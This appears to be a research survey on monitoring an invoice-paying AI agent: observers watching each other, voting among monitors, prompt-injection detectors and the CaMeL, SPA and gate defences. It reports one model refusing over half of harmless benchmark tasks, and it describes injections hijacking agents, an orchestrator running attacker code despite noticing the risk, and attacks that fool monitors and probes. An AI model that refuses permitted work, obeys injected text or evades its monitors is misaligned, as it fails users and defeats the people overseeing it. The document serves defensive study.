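An observer also has an easier task than Cohen's detector, because it watches what a program does instead of predicting everything it might do. Cohen thought that detection by behaviour was also undecidable. His example was a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. This technically makes it a virus, and whether its actions are harmful depends on the source code it receives. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector couldn't be perfect, and thinks the difficulty is in defining malicious behaviour. They seem to be answering different questions. An observer can tell whether the agent has just requested a payment to an account outside the supplier list.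 It is much harder to tell whether the request serves an attacker's purpose, which may depend on information the observer doesn't have.

An attacker's control of the observer is a more serious limit than undecidability. Cohen's proof shows only that an uncompromised detector must fail on some programs, and it may still be right about nearly all of them. An attacker who controls the observer can make it give a false report about even an obvious hijack, even if its original code was perfect.

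### An observer corrupted before it first runs

The attacks so far take over an observer that was sound to begin with. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes a way to corrupt a program before it ever runs. In Cohen's summary, Thompson's example is a C compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a back door that lets the compiler's author in. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both hidden functions to that version.

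The source code of both the compiler and the login program can therefore be clean. A programmer could read every line, find nothing wrong, recompile the compiler, and still end up with a corrupted login program.

A compiler could corrupt an observer in the same way, by recognising its source code and producing a version that never raises an alarm about one particular attacker. Self-checksumming wouldn't help. *VirtSC* explains that developers can calculate the expected hashes only after compilation, so the hashes would be calculated from the corrupted observer and would always match it. The company would also have no reports from before the corruption to rely on.

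Cohen proposed writing a new login program and a new compiler so different from the originals that the corrupted compiler couldn't recognise them in the time it takes to compile them, and so would add nothing to them. If the defenders knew how the compiler recognised its targets, a simpler change would probably be enough. The same approach could work for an observer, but it relies on the attacker not having anticipated the new version. The defenders would also still be relying on the operating system and the processor that run the new compiler, and either could be corrupt.

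### What can still give the attacker away

An attacker who captures the observer can't take back an alarm that has already left the machine. An observer that sends each alarm immediately is therefore more likely to get a warning out than one that saves them for an hourly report. Records kept on the machine are less safe, because the attacker can rewrite them. A partial solution is to authenticate each log entry with a key, derive the next key from it by a calculation that nobody can feasibly reverse, and erase the old one. An attacker who arrives later finds only the current key and can't forge earlier entries. They can still delete the log, so someone elsewhere needs to know that it should exist.

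An incomplete takeover can also leave evidence. Morse and Kozsik's guarantee covers this case, since a single untouched guard can still raise the alarm. The attacker may also control every process on the company's machine but not the bank's records. If the observer reports 40 payments and the bank has made 41, the company knows something is wrong without trusting the observer. This works better if the observer reports details as well as a verdict, because the attacker then has to invent details that agree with records they can't change.

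Elapsed time is hard to fake when the attacker can't reach the clock. Kovah and colleagues built a self-checksum that reads its own code millions of times, so an attacker who forges it with even one extra instruction per read must run millions of extra instructions. In their system, an outside verifier sends the challenge and times the response. A clock the attacker controls is useless because the attacker can record the readings from normal runs and replay them, as Morse and Kozsik note.

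A key can serve the same purpose if whatever holds it decides independently when to use it. The company's bank could require every payment to be signed by a separate device that signs only payments to accounts on its own supplier list. An attacker who controlled the observer could make it report "normal" indefinitely, but a payment to a new account would reach the bank without a valid signature.

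## Can several observers that watch each other detect an attack on one of them?

A designer can arrange observers in a loop so that each has at least one other watching it, which avoids an endless chain of observers added to watch the previous ones. If an attacker takes over one observer, another may detect the change and raise an alarm, but it needs a model of how the compromised observer normally behaves.

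### Learning what normal execution looks like

Writing such a model by hand is slow, so many observers learn it from examples. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes an influential method inspired by how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The observer records the order of a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and ignores details such as which file the program opens. A program's code mostly stays the same, so the same short sequences of calls keep recurring.

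Suppose a normal run makes these eight calls:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Here `mmap` makes a file or other block of data available in the program's memory, and `getrlimit` returns how much of a resource the program may use. An observer that looks three calls ahead stores which calls can follow each call, and at what distance. At the start of the run, it learns that `open` can be followed by `read` one place later and by `mmap` two or three places later. Later in the run, it learns that `open` can also be followed by `getrlimit` one place later and by `close` three places later.

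In a new run, the fourth call is `open` instead of `mmap`:

`open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Four pairs are missing from the observer's table:

- `open` three places after `open` (calls 1 and 4)
- `open` two places after `read` (calls 2 and 4)
- `open` one place after `open` (calls 4 and 5)
- `getrlimit` two places after `open` (calls 4 and 6)

A run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so changing one call produces a mismatch rate of 4/18, or about 22%.

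Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 messages designed to cover the range of its normal work, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With sequences of six calls, the table of normal pairs had only about 1,500 entries. When they compared other common programs with this table, between 5% and 32% of those programs' pairs didn't match.

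Attacks on sendmail produced lower mismatch rates. In one, an overlong log message overflowed a buffer and replaced part of the running program with the attacker's machine code, which opened a command shell with full privileges. Four runs of this attack had rates between 1.5% and 4.2%. Another attack, which misused a mail alias to overwrite files, had a rate of 0.3%. A harmless configuration error, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly, had a rate of 1.8%. Forrest and colleagues didn't set a threshold, and any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also have flagged the forwarding loop. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) explains that an attacker can also make an attack resemble normal activity by padding it with system calls that have no effect.

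The same method can monitor an observer. If an attacker replaces the invoice agent's observer with a loop that only sends "normal", a second observer that records the first one's steps will find reports with no comparisons before them.

### Two meta-levels in a loop

Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman studied observers that watch each other in an architecture they called distributed reflection. In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* (2003), they aimed for a system to detect hostile code and recover without outside help, even when the attack also affects the system's own monitoring components.

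They began with an agent in which one meta-level watches the object level, which does the agent's ordinary work. An attacker can disable that meta-level. Even without an attack, the meta-level can't tell whether its model of normal activity is wrong or incomplete, because it has nothing to check the model against. According to Kennedy, questioning that model requires another meta-level.

The simplest loop has two meta-levels, M1 and M2. Each monitors the other the same way it monitors the object level. Kennedy therefore treats "meta-level" as a role a component plays. M1 is an observer when it checks M2, and part of the observed system when M2 checks it. In most of Kennedy's examples, both also watch the object level, because M2 can't judge whether M1 responded correctly to a problem without seeing the problem.

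The observers M1 and M2 must run concurrently with the object level and with each other. If the object level had to pass control to M1, and M1 had to finish its checks before passing control to M2, a hijacked object level could keep control and neither observer would run. Running concurrently also lets M2 collect a more detailed trace of M1 as soon as something looks suspicious. In the invoice agent, this means running the observers as separate processes rather than as functions that the agent's loop calls.

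### Three phases of training

M2 needs to learn how M1 behaves when it is working properly, including how it responds to attacks. M1 makes no repairs while the system is healthy, so a model trained only on those periods would probably treat M1's first real repair as a fault. Kennedy's training procedure deals with this in three phases.

1. In a protected environment, both meta-levels learn the normal activity of the object level.
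2. The experimenters allow attacks on the object level only. M1 detects and repairs the damage while M2 records M1's activity and builds a model of it. Then they swap roles.
3. The system goes into operation, where an attack can hit any part of it. If M1 stops matching the model from phase 2, M2 repairs it, and the reverse.

M1 does not repair M2 before phase 3, so M2 has no examples of such a repair. The procedure relies on the assumption that repairing a meta-level looks much like repairing the object level. Kennedy considers this reasonable because a meta-level uses the same mechanisms for both.

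The method also requires that no hostile code be present in phase 1 or 2, because the observers would learn its activity as normal. The loop therefore offers little protection against an observer that an attacker corrupted before it first ran.

### Attack and repair in the Treasure simulation

The experiments took place in Treasure, the simulated world where a vehicle collects treasure and avoids ditches. The vehicle must also recharge its energy supply. Its treasure gradually loses value, and if the total falls below a minimum, the system "dies". This gives the observers evidence, separate from the trace, of how well the vehicle is doing.

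Kennedy describes learning from the traces of fired rules as finding classes of activity in the patterns, and cites Kennedy and Sloman's *Acquiring a Self-Model to Enable Autonomous Recovery from Faults and Intrusions* (2002) for the method. When a meta-level finds an unfamiliar pattern while the vehicle's situation unexpectedly worsens, it immediately replaces the affected rules with a trusted backup.

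The implementation had two agents with identical object levels and a meta-level each, M1 and M2. Each meta-level could read and modify the other, but it couldn't intervene in the other agent's object level. The experimenters injected the faults themselves. Some affected the vehicle's perception, for example so that it failed to register a nearby ditch, and others affected the components for detecting and repairing failures. If an attack disabled both M1 and the perception rules it looked after, M2 could restore M1, and M1 could then restore the rules.

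Kennedy and Sloman report that the system recovered from certain kinds of hostile code that made it take wrong decisions, even when some of its self-monitoring components were also disabled. So one observer can make up for the loss of another, at least in a small simulation. However, the experimenters chose the faults, and they did not test the system against an opponent who studied the observers and tried to evade them. A disabled observer is also easier to recognise than one that behaves as usual and changes only its final report.

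Requiring the vehicle's situation to worsen may delay detection. If M2 applies the same double test to M1, it will ignore a disabled M1 until the vehicle gets into trouble. That might be acceptable for a simulated vehicle, but the invoice agent's first sign of trouble could be a payment that the company can't recover.

Repair works only if the attacker can't write to the backup. Otherwise, M2 will install the attacker's code itself. Even a clean backup restores the flaw that the attacker used the first time. Letting M2 repair M1 is also dangerous because an attacker who captures M2 gains its permission to rewrite M1.

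Two observers can also each report that the other is faulty. Kennedy suggests that the first meta-level to decide on an action should announce it, which stops the others from acting. This prevents two honest observers from undoing each other's repairs, but a hostile one could make sure it always announced first. Kennedy accepts that a meta-level containing hostile code could do damage quickly, and for that case points to majority voting, a standard technique in fault-tolerant computing.

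A later version had three meta-levels, each watching the other two. Voting was now part of their normal behaviour, so the training had to include it. Kennedy says this worked in a restricted artificial environment but remains a significant challenge for large real systems, where training would have to happen in parallel instead of one step after another. She also expects some gaps in coverage in practice, and gives no detection rate that a designer could apply elsewhere.

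### Checking against the programmer's intentions

Kennedy's observers learn what is normal by watching, whereas AWDRAT, a prototype from the 2000s, relies on a programmer's description of the program. The description divides the program into components, specifies the order in which data and control pass between them, and states what must be true before and after each component runs.

AWDRAT uses this description to generate wrappers, small pieces of code around the program's functions that report when each function starts and finishes. A monitor compares these reports with the description. If a function starts when the description doesn't allow it, or one of the conditions fails, AWDRAT suspends the program. It then estimates which files, data or code the attacker has probably corrupted and tries to continue without them. For example, if a malformed image file appears to have exploited a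 flaw in a fast image-loading library, AWDRAT can switch to a slower library without the flaw.

For the invoice agent, the description might require that a plan exist before every payment and that the account number match the supplier's entry. It could also cover the steps for adding a supplier, so that a genuine new supplier wouldn't set off an alarm just for being new. But someone has to write the description and keep it up to date.

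In a test with 59 simulated attacks on a program for planning military flights, AWDRAT detected 54. It detected every attempt to open a forbidden network connection, write to a forbidden file or launch another program. In the five attacks it missed, the hostile code changed flight data by calling the program's own functions while the program was legitimately using them. AWDRAT's description of the program permitted those calls, much as a control-flow graph permits an attack that uses only allowed jumps.

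All 59 attacks targeted the flight planner, so the test provides no evidence about an attacker who takes over AWDRAT itself. But a monitor of this kind could work well alongside one that learns from traces. It may catch an attack that looks statistically ordinary but breaks a stated condition, while the trace-based monitor may catch one that the programmer didn't foresee but that produces an unusual trace.

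### Three votes and one flaw

Suppose three observers watch the invoice agent and each other, and the company acts on whatever at least two of them report. An attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each one. If the captures are independent, the attacker gains a majority with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The chance of capturing exactly two observers is 0.027, and the chance of capturing all three is 0.001, so voting reduces the risk from 10% to 2.8%.

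Now suppose that all three observers run the same code, and that the attacker can capture them only through one flaw in it. The attacker has a 10% chance of finding that flaw. The attacker captures either all three observers or none, so the probability of a captured majority is also 10%, and the company is no safer than with one observer.

Most real systems presumably fall in between. In the middle column of the table, the attacker has a 5% chance of compromising every observer at once through a shared flaw. If that fails, the attacker has a separate chance of about 5.3% of compromising each observer, which keeps the overall risk for each at 10%.

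| Number of observers | Majority captured: independent | Majority captured: half the risk shared | Majority captured: all the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.0% | 10% |

A few extra observers remove most of the independent risk, but they don't reduce the shared risk. On the middle column's figures, a company with three observers would reduce its risk much more by fixing the shared flaw than by adding four observers.

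The company can detect an attack without an honest majority if it investigates whenever any observer raises an alarm. The attacker then has to capture all three observers to stay hidden, which has a probability of only 0.1% if captures are independent. However, this rule produces more false alarms. If each intact observer independently raises a false alarm in 2% of reporting periods, at least one of the three will do so in 5.9% of periods, while two or more will do so in only 0.12%. An attacker who has captured one observer can also disrupt the company's work by sending alarms whenever they like.

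One way to manage this is a graduated response. Forrest and colleagues describe a system called pH that slows a suspicious program, with a delay that grows with the number of abnormal system calls the program has made. The company could similarly hold payments for review after one alarm and restore the agent from a backup only after two.

### Where independence could come from

Observers can differ because they learned from different histories. In their 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues compare profiles of the same printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of New Mexico. Only 29% of the distinct system-call sequences in the MIT profile also appeared in the New Mexico profile. An attack designed to look normal at MIT might therefore be obvious in New Mexico. The attacker would need to know each site's usage as well as the program's source code.

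This kind of diversity protects a group of sites better than it protects one machine. Three observers that learn from the same invoice agent in the same week will see the same traces, so if they also use the same method, they will learn the same model and miss the same attacks.

Kennedy also argues that if M2 uses the same knowledge and methods as M1, it has no grounds for questioning M1's conclusions. She suggests that M1 could examine which rules fired while M2 examines successive snapshots of short-term memory. In the invoice agent, one observer could check the order of the steps and another could check how the supplier list changes. An attacker who adds a false supplier without changing the order of the steps would get past the first check but might fail the second.

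Different models don't remove the observers' shared dependence on one operating system. That takes something like separate hardware for an observer.

### When a captured observer tells different stories

Counting votes is simple if each observer reports directly to the company. With 2f + 1 observers, the honest ones still have a majority after an attacker captures f of them, so three observers can tolerate one capture. Getting the honest observers to agree is harder when nobody outside counts the votes, as in Kennedy's system, where the meta-levels themselves decide which one to repair.

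A captured observer can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different observers. Fault-tolerance researchers call this an arbitrary or Byzantine fault. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, without unforgeable signatures, agreement despite f such faults requires at least 3f + 1 participants, or four observers if one is captured.

To see why three aren't enough, call them A, B and C. A sends its verdict to the other two, who then tell each other what they received. Suppose B receives "alarm" from A, while C claims that A sent it "normal". There are two explanations:

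- A is honest and sent "alarm" to both, and C is lying about it.
- A is captured and sent "alarm" to B but "normal" to C, and C is telling the truth.

B receives the same messages in both cases. If A is honest, B has to accept A's verdict, so B must settle on "alarm" whenever it receives these messages. If A is captured, C receives "normal" from A and a report from B that A sent "alarm". By the same reasoning, C must settle on "normal", so the two honest observers disagree.

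A fourth observer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D compare what A sent them and accept the majority version. If A is captured, the other three are honest and all compare the same three messages, so they reach the same answer. If C is captured instead, B and D each still have two true copies of A's verdict and only one false copy, from C.

The bound of 3f + 1 depends on each observer being able to tell who sent a message and on messages arriving within a known time. If the observers can sign their messages with keys that the attacker can't use, C can't forge a message from A, and 2f + 1 observers are enough for a majority vote. But if there is no known limit on how long messages take, the vote needs 3f + 1 observers even with signatures. On a single machine, the operating system usually delivers the messages and identifies the senders, so an attacker who controls the operating system can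 break these conditions without capturing any observer.

Tolerating one arbitrary fault takes four meta-levels, and Kennedy's design has three. Three could be enough if something prevented a captured meta-level from sending conflicting reports to the other two, such as a shared record that all three can read and none can change afterwards.

A fourth observer also gives the attacker another target. If each observer has an independent 10% risk of capture, the attacker has a 5.2% chance of capturing two or more of four observers, compared with 2.8% for two or more of three. Adding an honest vote counter outside the machine may therefore help more than adding another observer inside it.

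The theorem concerns the number of faults, regardless of their cause. Thirty-one observers can tolerate ten captures, but if they all run the same flawed program, an attacker who finds the flaw may capture all thirty-one.

### Copies of one language model

A company could run three copies of one language model and ask each whether the invoice agent's trace looks normal. The copies have the same weights, but they may give different answers because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Whether a vote among the copies helps depends on how their mistakes are distributed.

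Suppose that each of three copies accepts 10% of hijacked traces as normal. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts 2.8% of hijacked traces. At the other extreme, all three copies accept the same traces, and a majority accepts 10%. A developer who tests only one copy will measure 10% in both cases.

Attackers have a reason to look for traces that fool every copy. If they have access to the same model, they can test many versions of an attack in private and use one that succeeds almost every time. Random variation between the copies gives little protection against an attack chosen this way.

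Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if errors were spread evenly over three wrong options. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

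These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not captures by an attacker, so their figures can't be used directly in the voting calculation. They still make independence a poor default assumption. If two models each miss 10% of hijacks, and the second misses half of those the first misses, then 5% of hijacks get past both, five times the 1% that independence would predict. A company can measure this overlap by running both models on the same staged attacks, though a new kind of attack may produce a different result.

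Giving the observers different information may help more than changing the model. One observer could read the full text of each invoice, while another sees only the amounts, account numbers and order of the tool calls. Hostile instructions in an invoice would then reach only the first observer, unless the attacker could fit them into one of those fields. A third observer could be an ordinary program that checks a few fixed rules about payments, because no text in an invoice can make it skip those rules.

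Letting these observers watch each other can undo some of the benefit. If the second observer reads the first's free-text explanation of its verdict, hostile text from the invoice can pass from one to the other. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the observers' messages to a fixed set of values, such as "normal" or "alarm" and the number of the suspicious step. The second observer then has less evidence about how the first reached its verdict, so it has to check the trace itself.

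## Can a language-model agent notice that injected text is directing it?

An attacker can take control of the invoice agent without corrupting any memory. The model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice as a single stream of text, and its reply selects the next tool. If a sentence in the invoice leads the model to schedule a payment that nobody asked for, every machine instruction still runs as designed, so the framework's control-flow integrity (CFI) checks pass and a checksum of its code matches.

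In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite cases from commercial products. In one, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking on anything. In another, a message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

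The invoice agent's trace shows which tool the model called, but not whose text led to the call. An observer therefore has to spot the injected instruction or recognise that the tool call doesn't fit the user's request.

### A hijack in the action trace

In the notation of Triedman and colleagues, A₁^α means that agent 1 takes action α, A₁^α(d) means that the action involves a document d, and each arrow leads to the next action. If d′ is the attacker's document, a hijacked trace looks like this:

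A₁^α → … → Aₙ^σ(d′) → attack trace

The attacker chooses every action after agent n reads d′, and could include the user's original task to avoid suspicion.

An agent that reads a false error message in a file may pass it on to the orchestrator as its own finding, and the orchestrator then trusts it. Averaged across models, malicious web pages made the tested systems run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it every time. Older injection attacks, aimed at single agents, almost never made the systems run the attacker's code, so testing each agent on its own could have missed the problem.

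Recognising the danger didn't always stop the orchestrator from running the attacker's code. In one run, it reasoned that executing a file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created a dummy file, read that, and concluded that the dummy file wasn't what the user wanted. It then went back to the original file and ran the attacker's code.

### Resisting an injection and noticing one

Benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. A low rate doesn't show that the model noticed the attacks. The model may have ignored the injected text without recognising it as an attack, or tried to follow it and failed, and in both cases the operator gets no warning.

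Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless user tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. According to *ATrust* (2026), attacks on undefended agents succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 8.3% of the time with the newer Kimi-K2.5. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted the benchmark to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and never with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They succeeded 2.1% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

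Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. They cite a large exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. Results also vary greatly between fixed benchmarks. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks succeeded an average of 90.6% of the time across four models when agents chose one step at a time. The average was 79.1% when agents first wrote a plan, apparently because the plan helped the models recognise instructions that didn't belong.

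Fable 5's low rate came with many refusals. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even when they contained no injection, a false-alarm rate of 54% if each refusal counts as an alarm. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated features of the benchmark with attacks, in which case the false-alarm rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

### Detectors that read text or activations

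A developer can use a separate detector, such as a language model that reads the text and judges whether it contains an injection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a Llama model as a judge with four prompts, on about 10,000 indirect injections and harmless texts. With one prompt, the judge caught 11% of the injections and raised false alarms on 1.4% of the harmless texts. With another, it caught 93% and raised false alarms on 18.9%. If one text in a hundred contained an injection, fewer than one in twenty of the alarms raised with this prompt would be correct.

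Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations as the model processes the text. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the probe in the same study caught 68.2% of indirect injections, compared with 46.0% for the judge. Probes also add little computation because the agent's model already computes the activations. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, citing the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks.

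A probe can score well without learning to detect injections. Developers usually train one on runs that contain an attack, with a positive label for the moment just after the agent reads the injected text and negative labels for the other moments. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step number and the length of the text, and no data from inside the model. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the probes' scores.

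They then trained new probes with better negative examples, including the same moment in a run without the injection and harmless text in the same format as the attack. The table gives median results for six open models at the default threshold. The last column is for applications absent from the training data.

| Text the agent has just read | Flagged, usual training | Flagged, new training | Flagged, new training, new applications |
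|---|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| Harmless text in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 15% |
| Attacker's request as plain text | 98% | 96% | 58% |

The new training removed most of the false alarms, but the probes missed many plain-text attacks in unfamiliar applications. These misses may matter less than their number suggests, because for four of the six models, the agent obeyed far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones. With a stricter threshold, the new probes caught 95% of the attacks that the agent had obeyed in familiar applications and 82% in unfamiliar ones.

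False alarms remain the larger problem. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and that a probe passes suspicious text to a slower second check. At the default threshold, the new probes send 74,000 of every million outputs to the second check, compared with 315,000 for the usual probes. Only 10,000 of the million contain an attack, so at least 86% of the new probes' alarms are false.

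### A judge reads the attacker's text too

A judge has to read an invoice to decide whether it contains an injection, so the attacker can include text meant for the judge. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) makes this point about judges that read an agent's whole context before approving or denying its tool calls. An attacker who controls only inputs can therefore influence this kind of observer without access to its memory or code.

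The problem is worse when the agent judges its own context, because the model answering "is something directing me?" is the one the attacker has already influenced. An injection that changes the agent's next tool call could also change that answer. With a separate judge, the attacker has to fool two models, although text that fools one may well fool the other.

A probe doesn't follow instructions, so a sentence in an invoice can't simply tell it to answer "no". But the attacker's text still determines the activations that the probe reads. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test attackers who exploit this. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), some attacks were revised versions of ones the model had resisted, but the attackers never saw the detectors' scores. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) did test an attacker who optimised against the probe, and the probe's detection rate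 fell from 100% to 48% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also distinguishes detecting that an injection is present from detecting that it has compromised the model. The invoice agent needs both. Detecting an injection that the agent ignored can help the company block the sender, but only detecting a compromise shows that the agent has been hijacked.

### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

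CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, doesn't depend on any model noticing an injection. It limits the agent to the steps in a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL as a form of control-flow integrity for agents.

Two language models divide the work. The privileged model receives the trusted information and writes a Python program that specifies the tool calls. It never receives what the tools return. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs from it, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check security policies before each tool call.

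Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to pay this month's invoices from suppliers on file. The privileged model might write a program that does the following for each invoice:

1. It asks the quarantined model for the supplier's name and the amount.
2. It looks up the supplier's account in the company's own list.
3. If the supplier is on the list, it schedules the payment.

An instruction in the invoice to email the supplier list to someone can't take effect, because the program has no step that sends email. The instruction may cause the quarantined model to return a strange answer, but that answer is only a value in the program.

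The attacker can still influence that value. By changing the name or the amount, they can affect which branch the program takes and how much it pays, much as some attacks on ordinary programs use only permitted jumps. CaMeL's policies, which someone has to write, are meant to catch harmful values. An injection that fails produces no alarm, so the company may never learn that someone tried.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

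CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, another could send messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

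The orchestrator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model wrote a plan that included the extra email. The system as a whole was hijacked even though the database agent, the orchestrator and the messaging agent each followed their own plans.

The researchers also proved that this problem occurs in any system where agents call each other as tools, provided that there are at least two agents, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and a user can ask an agent to pass the result of one call into the next. In such a system, some request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan.

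The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents in two. The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the trusted instruction, while values from tools are passed separately and hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks were fixed, but the defence doesn't rely on recognising their wording, so a reworded injection shouldn't be able to add a step either.

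### Invoices that wait until Tuesday

Stored data can carry an attack from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example much like the invoice agent. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and the attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent's planner reads the stored text, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan is correct, the agent may send the money to the attacker's account.

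SPA calls its planner once per request, before any tool runs, and gives it only descriptions of stored results, such as "details of the Acme invoice", never their contents. The planner writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of steps, so SPA can check every flow of data before execution. If a plan fails the check, SPA rejects the request without giving the planner another attempt, so nobody can use the error messages to refine an unsafe plan.

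Every value has a confidentiality level C and an integrity level I, which represent how secret and how trustworthy it is. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

Data can go to a destination only if the destination is cleared for data that secret and the data is as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value made from several others gets the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Steps inside a branch inherit the label of the condition that led to them, so an attacker can't use an untrusted value to trigger a sensitive step in the plan.

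Stored values keep their labels, so on Tuesday the account number and amount from the invoice are still too untrusted for the payment tool. A strict policy would stop the invoice agent from making payments based on anything it had read in an invoice, so it couldn't do most of its job.

On AgentDojo, with one request per task, turning on the flow checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to 0.0%, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks prevented only four of 949 attacks from succeeding, because planning first had already stopped almost all of them. On a version with several requests per task, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

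That comparison probably understates the value of the checks. The attacks mainly tried to inject instructions, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests only weakly cover attacks that wait in storage. A fixed plan can miss an attack such as a false account number in an otherwise normal invoice, which the flow checks would stop.

### A gate in front of each action

A less restrictive approach is to let particular untrusted values through after checking them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a gate between the model's proposed action and the tool. The model may read untrusted text and propose anything it likes. The gate then takes the proposal through six steps:

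1. It converts the action into a standard form, the manifest.
2. It checks that every protected field, such as the recipient of a payment, has a value from an authorised source.
3. It checks that the action's exact effect, such as the changes a patch would make to a repository, has been authorised.
4. It checks for permission to carry out this action now.
5. It uses up that permission and issues a temporary pass.
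6. It runs the tool with that pass.

Trusted code can give an untrusted value permission to fill one specific field. In the invoice agent, the code might compare the amount on an invoice with the company's order and, if they match, allow that amount in the amount field. That permission wouldn't let the invoice's contents set the account or mark the payment as approved. Each permission works only once, so an instruction to repeat a payment would fail even if every field were correct.

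The models often proposed actions that the gate had to stop. In one test, they chose an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. Telling them the policy reduced this to 67 cases, which is still more than one in five.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system in 720 live AgentDojo episodes across six experimental conditions, and the agents completed 199 tasks safely. No unauthorised action got through in the conditions that used the gate. In 400 episodes of coding work on software repositories, the agents completed 231 tasks safely, again with no unauthorised actions. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change had no authorisation, and 35 because the authorised change didn't accomplish the task. The 61 cases are the clearest sign that the gate can stop agents from completing tasks, though some of those changes may have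 deserved rejection.

The gate protects only the tools that developers route through it, and its rules are hard to write correctly. An audit of the policies for 24 tools initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including overly broad permissions and unprotected effects. The guarantee also assumes a trusted host, meaning the attacker doesn't control the software that runs the gate. Santos-Grueiro states that a compromised host can misreport where values came from, and that proving the host's integrity to an outsider requires a separate mechanism.

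### The cost in completed tasks

The available measurements aren't directly comparable, but most show a substantial loss.

| Defence | Test | Change in completed tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo under attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61.5% to 37.0% | *ATrust* |
| CaMeL on each agent | Industrial tasks, average of five models | Down 21.6 points | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL on each agent | Same tasks, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | Down 13.4 points | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
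| SPA's flow checks | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% to 29.0% | Girrens and Wang |
| SPA's flow checks | Several requests per task, same model | 62.5% to 35.3% | Girrens and Wang |

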